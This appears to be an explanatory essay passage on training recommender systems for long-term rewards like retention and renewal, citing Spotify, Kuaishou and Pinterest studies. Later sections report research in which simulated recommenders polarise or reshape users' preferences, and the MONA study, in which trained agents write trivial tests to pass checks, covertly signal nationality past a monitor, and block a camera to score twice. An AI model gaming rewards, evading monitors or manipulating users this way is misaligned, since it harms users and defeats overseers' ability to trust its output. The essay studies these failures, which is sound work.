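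In a small test that Rastogi and colleagues built to allow comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning, the nested method matched the standard algorithm's late reward with between 1/10 and 1/62 as many late observations. The test favored the nested method because its fast policy had nothing to learn, since it just picked the items with the highest relevance scores, and its slow policy chose among only eight settings.

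### Three experiments with simulated late rewards

The main experiments are larger, but formulas or language models produced every late reward in them.

In the first, a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B held conversations of five turns. Another language model played the user, either a child who wanted to avoid harmful content or an expert who wanted accurate answers, and rated each reply. A larger model then scored the whole conversation as satisfactory or not. The slow policy could weight harmlessness at 0.8 and helpfulness at 0.2, or the reverse. It earned the highest score for whole conversations with both users, while each fixed weighting suited only one of them. Training on the rating of each reply did worse over five turns, because some harmful answers looked acceptable on their own. But with two users and two settings, the slow policy had very little to learn.

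The second experiment had three timescales. Simulated users asked ten times what they should eat, and a fast policy chose one of ten cuisine specialists to answer. The short-term reward measured how well the answer fitted the user's preferred cuisine. A medium-term policy set how random the chatbot's wording was, from 0 (always the most likely word) to 1. The medium-term reward stood for weekly return, and it depended mostly on relevance for some users and mostly on variety for others. Rastogi and colleagues trained on 1,500 users, tested on 300 and averaged the results over five runs. They also varied the noise in the system's information about each user.

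| Choice of randomness | Weekly return, usual noise (0.1) | Weekly return, high noise (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nested policy, chosen per user | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 0 for everyone | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 for everyone | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 for everyone | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 for everyone | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 for everyone | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 1 for everyone | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Random choice | 0.66 | 0.47 |

A setting of 0 gave the best short-term reward and the worst weekly return. The nested policy led at all six noise levels tested, though at the usual level its lead over the best fixed setting (0.09) was about the size of the variation between runs.

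They then added renewal as a third level. For half of the user types, renewal followed weekly return. The others didn't want to use the service every week, and their renewal depended on whether the service suited that preference. The slowest policy could set the medium one to maximise weekly return either without limit or only up to 0.8. The system with all three levels earned the most renewals and gave up little on the other two rewards, while the system without the renewal level had the highest weekly return. The medium-term and long-term optima differed only because the researchers had written that difference into the formula for renewal.

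The third experiment used KuaiRand, a dataset of real users and videos from Kuaishou, with 7,829 users for training and 1,174 for testing. A model ranked videos by predicted clicks, and the slow policy could boost one category of video for each user. The simulated return rate depended on a preference for one category that did not show up in clicks. As the number of user groups and video categories rose from two to five, the nested policy kept a high return rate but lost some clicks. Boosting the same category for everyone did worse. The nested policy also tolerated fairly large errors in the ranking model, which matters because a real service would keep retraining that model.

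These results show that the method can find a planted long-term preference from scarce signals, but not whether real renewals have such a convenient structure. Rastogi and colleagues list the lack of public data with several real timescales as a limitation, and say they have begun work with industrial partners. Their theory also treats each month's subscriber as an independent draw, so it leaves out the possibility that one month's choice changes what the subscriber wants the next month.

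### Learning before the outcome is complete

The strongest real evidence comes from Spotify, where Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, worked with a late reward that they could observe: the number of days in the 60 after discovering a podcast on which a person listened to it. An earlier Spotify system already ranked podcasts by

(chance that a person tries the show if it appears) × (expected listening days in the next 60).

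The second factor could use only discoveries at least 60 days old. Every new show therefore got the same default value, whether people kept listening to it or abandoned it at once.

But a show's first ten days reveal a good deal about the next fifty. The researchers treated a show as a list of 60 unknown daily listening rates. From older shows they learned typical rates and how strongly the rate on one day predicts the rate on another, then updated their estimate for each new show daily. Suppose that shows average 4 listening days, with a standard deviation of 1, and that early data for a new show give an estimate of 6, with a standard error of 0.5. Weighting each figure by one over its variance gives (4 × 1 + 6 × 4) / 5 = 5.6, with a remaining uncertainty of 0.45. In their model, the upper bound on the reward lost by recommending worse shows shrinks roughly in proportion to this uncertainty.

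Zhang and colleagues first replayed records of 200 podcasts. An algorithm that learned only from whether people came back on the second day kept losing reward throughout. One that waited for the full 60 days did about as badly until the first complete results arrived. An algorithm that used partial results did almost as well as a hypothetical one that saw the whole outcome immediately. When a new show replaced an old one every day, the partial-results algorithm lost less than half as much reward as either of the other two. Without knowledge from older shows, it did no better than the one that waited.

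Spotify then ran a two-month experiment with hundreds of millions of users. It changed only the ranking on one shelf of the home page, and the comparison group kept the system that waited 60 days. Both groups saw almost the same number of recommendations. For recently released shows, each recommendation led to nearly 30% more discoveries and over 50% more listening days and minutes over the following 60 days. Over all shows, discoveries, the early measure, fell slightly, while the late measures, listening days and minutes per recommendation, rose by 7% and more than 10%. Spotify has since used the method for podcast recommendations across the app.

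The live version never recommended a show just to learn about it, so the gain came from interpreting partial results better. The outcome counted only listening that followed directly from a recommendation on that shelf. The researchers don't report whether people listened more in total, enjoyed it more or kept their subscriptions.

### Training on return visits

Kuaishou trained a ranking policy on a reward closer to retention. In the system that Cai and colleagues describe, eight models predict what a user will do with each video, such as watch it, like it or comment. The policy sets the weight of each prediction in the ranking, and its main reward is higher when the user returns to the app sooner. The discount factor is 1 within a visit and 0.95 between visits, which gives the policy an effective horizon of about 20 visits.

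The researchers adapted the training to the difficulties they had found. They divide each gap by a predicted gap, so the policy gets little credit when someone who always returns quickly does so again. They also train separate policies for very active and less active users. Because returns are so rare, they add watch time and interactions as a helper reward, with the same weight as the return-time objective, so the policy still learns partly from early feedback.

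In a simulator based on KuaiRand, the full method brought users back after 1.89 days on average, against 2.04 for a standard search for good weights. A stripped-down version that looked only at the next return reached 2.00, and one that also counted later returns reached 1.96. In the live app, the gains over the same standard search built up for about 100 days, reaching 0.45% more app openings, 0.2% more daily users, and increases of 0.053% and 0.063% in the shares of users returning after one day and seven days. These gains are small but valuable, because *SaFRO* (2026), a later study of Kuaishou's search function, puts the app's daily users above 400 million, and 0.2% of that is more than 800,000 people. The live comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the late reward, because the two systems also differed in how they learned.

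Other attempts also show that retention is hard to use as a training signal. *AURO* (2023) trained for it on a short-video platform and reports that other parts of the platform can disturb the signal. It tested few rival methods on live users because a poor one could bore or annoy them. *SaFRO* evaluated retention offline with a model that predicts whether someone will return the next day. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports gains of 0.67% and 0.36% in seven-day retention on another Chinese video platform from isolating signs that viewers merely tolerated what they saw. Those gains are larger than Kuaishou's and came from cleaner early feedback, but the platforms and the systems compared were different.

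Pinterest has gone back to early signals, but it chooses them by their relation to retention. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, studied people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. They looked for behaviour on a given day that preceded at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these people became that active. A model trained on their behaviour ranked a person who did above one who didn't 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

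Glancing at many categories looked like a good sign when the researchers compared a day with the user's own past days, but it became a bad sign once they controlled for how many images the person had seen. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth were good signs either way. Pinterest now rewards its recommender for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation later in the same visit, and penalises it when people open an image and leave within a second. Wang and colleagues report that online experiments improved both engagement and retention. They acknowledge that their evidence linking long visits to quick returns is observational, so a hidden common cause, such as planning a wedding, could explain part of the link.

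### When a longer horizon rewards changing the user

All these systems treat what users want as fixed. If a recommender can change what users want, the policy that earns the most long-term reward may be one that makes users easier to satisfy.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The first one the system shows him earns a reward of −100 but turns him into a believer, and each one after that earns 100. Showing him none earns 0. Over one step, the system gets the most reward by leaving Bob alone. Over two steps, converting him and leaving him alone earn the same total. Over three or more, the system gets the most reward by converting him, even though Bob would have refused if asked beforehand.

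A general version of this result can be proved for a simple class of problems in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than under the best policy that avoids it, the change is optimal over a long enough horizon. Changing the person reduces reward once, while the benefit recurs at every step. If the change loses 1,000 units of reward and then gains 1 per step, influence becomes worthwhile after 1,000 steps.

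A longer horizon can also remove a harmful incentive, for example by making the reward reflect the later loss of trust that clickbait causes. Suppose the video service has three possible policies. An ordinary policy brings 10 visits a week. Clickbait brings 12 in the first week and 9 a week after that. A habit-forming policy brings 7 a week for four weeks, while it builds up compulsive viewing that subscribers would have refused if asked, and 12 a week after that.

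| Horizon | Ordinary | Clickbait | Habit-forming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| 4 weeks | 40 | 39 | 28 |
| 8 weeks | 80 | 75 | 76 |
| 12 weeks | 120 | 111 | 124 |
| 26 weeks | 260 | 237 | 292 |

In this example, a horizon between four and nine weeks selects the ordinary policy, but a safe range doesn't always exist. If the habit took only one week to form, clickbait would win for horizons of one or two weeks and the habit-forming policy for three or more, so the ordinary policy would never be the sole winner. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

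Simulated recommenders do learn such policies. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), users' tastes could drift, and users with certain tastes were easier to please because their choices were more predictable. A recommender trained over a long horizon drove most users towards one such taste, and one trained over a short horizon had a weaker effect in the same direction. The researchers also scored what each user consumed against the user's original tastes and against the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations.

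| Recommender | Engagement | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system earned 31% more engagement with material that the users' earlier selves would have found worthless. The recommender in the last row had the other two scores added to its reward. It earned less engagement but did far better on those two scores. A real platform can't see tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. That model estimated the sum of the three scores for one unpenalised recommender at 7.17, when the true sum was 3.36, but still ranked it below the penalised version. Penalising every departure from random drift would also discourage good changes, such as acquiring a taste for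 opera.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found a pattern that looks more deliberate. Their system made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation assumed that material from the opposing side makes people more partisan, as some studies of social media suggest. The trained system first inferred left-wing users' preferences, then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. Once these had made the users more partisan, it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse for right-wing users and did not use this strategy on centrists.

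A crude policy earned similar reward by recommending at random for ten steps and then repeating whatever had worked best. Yet each time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, it settled on the polarising policy. A small advantage in reward may be enough to produce manipulation, and a developer could prevent it with little loss of reward by choosing the cruder policy.

None of these studies shows that a deployed recommender has learned to do this. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of such influence in practice had not been measured, and they had chosen a simulation in which a long-horizon system would act on the incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their environment highly abstracted and say it reveals little about how the problem would appear in reality. People's preferences can shift with use. In the British trial, a month with a warm chatbot left people wanting more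 AI companionship, but the researchers set the warmth and no system learned to exploit the effect.

Kuaishou's live results can't settle the question either, because people would open the app more often if its videos had improved or if it had made them more dependent. Distinguishing the two would require a measure other than return visits, such as whether users given the new system are more or less willing to give up the app for a month.

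Changing the reward instead of the horizon also causes problems. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences count when those preferences change. If the system serves people's wishes at each moment, it earns more reward by converting Bob. If it serves only their initial wishes, it may hold them to views they would have outgrown, or push them towards an ambition, such as becoming a poet, that makes them miserable once they achieve it. The most cautious rule permits a policy only if it does at least as well as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to hold. In Bob's case, that rule permits only doing nothing.

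### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

Another proposal keeps the short horizon and moves the foresight into the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, train an agent to choose each action a in state s to maximise only

(immediate reward for a in s) + (approval of a in s).

The overseer bases the approval on how useful they expect the action to be later, judged when the agent acts. Nothing that happens afterwards affects the agent's reward for that action. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training gives it no reason to prepare a later trick that the overseer doesn't understand.

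The three-state agent that stopped short of its goal shows why the short horizon matters. Its learned reward was 97.1 for the intermediate state and 99.0 for the goal, but it stayed in the intermediate state because it added up rewards over time. An agent that looks only one step ahead would choose the goal. A reward that reflects long-term judgement can therefore guide a short-horizon agent correctly even when it misleads a long-horizon one.

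Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in three settings where ordinary training went wrong. In two of them the agent was a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and both training methods received exactly the same rewards:

- Writing code. The agent wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. An evaluator rewarded tests for being correct, but not for covering the task. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, for example ones that all had the same answer, followed by code that passed them and failed proper tests. The short-sighted agent had a lower score in training and did better on the proper tests.
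- Judging loans. The agent summarised an application without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, and the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training led the agent to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, which the monitor almost never caught. The short-sighted agent scored about as high as anyone could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on the form made no difference to its decisions.
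- Pushing blocks. An agent on a grid earned 1 for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw this happen. With a long horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one block and scored twice. With a horizon of one step and good approval, it scored once as intended.

In the block task, the researchers also varied the overseer's foresight by adding noise to it. As approval became less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it cheated again if the horizon was too long. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating, though a designer who didn't already know about the camera trick would have trouble finding that horizon.

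The method rules out any good strategy that the overseer can't recognise. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, top players at first thought one of its moves was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. Training on their first judgement would have discouraged the move. The method also doesn't stop an agent from misleading its overseer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't cure flattery in individual chatbot replies, and for the systems of early 2025 they recommended better monitoring instead.

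Approval also has to come from a forecast rather than from results. In one variant of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the decision-maker read each summary and used the quality of its decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to that copy. This seems to conflict with the shopping experiments, where judging advice after a simulated outcome made chatbots more honest. The findings probably differ because the chatbot couldn't influence the simulated outcome, whereas the loan decision depended on the agent's summary.

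Recommenders are closer to the loan task, because the system has influenced users for months before they decide whether to renew. Spotify's ranking resembles the DeepMind method, since it chooses each list by a forecast of later listening. But the forecast is based on past results, so a show that hooks people counts as a good show. Ranking this way removes the reward for multi-step strategies, such as polarising someone first and profiting later, but still rewards single recommendations that form a habit. An overseer in the DeepMind sense would have to judge whether a recommendation will be good for a person a year from now, and the forecasting experiments on platforms show that even predicting renewal is difficult.

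### Retention is also a proxy

A return visit counts the same whether someone comes back out of enjoyment, habit or boredom. Rastogi and colleagues invented the users in their second experiment who didn't want to open the app every week, but such people exist. A system trained on the time until the next visit would count their long gaps between visits as failure, even if they were satisfied.

The subscribers who stopped paying once their cards expired showed that renewal has the same weakness. Suppose the video service adds a policy E to its original four. E recommends the same videos as C but doesn't remind people that a payment is due, and its renewal rate is 0.75 instead of C's 0.70. No subscriber is better off, and some pay for months they don't use. A system trained on renewal will choose E. More data, a better method of assigning credit or a longer horizon would only make it choose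 E more reliably. To rank C above E, the service would need a different measurement, such as how many subscribers still want to pay after a clear reminder.
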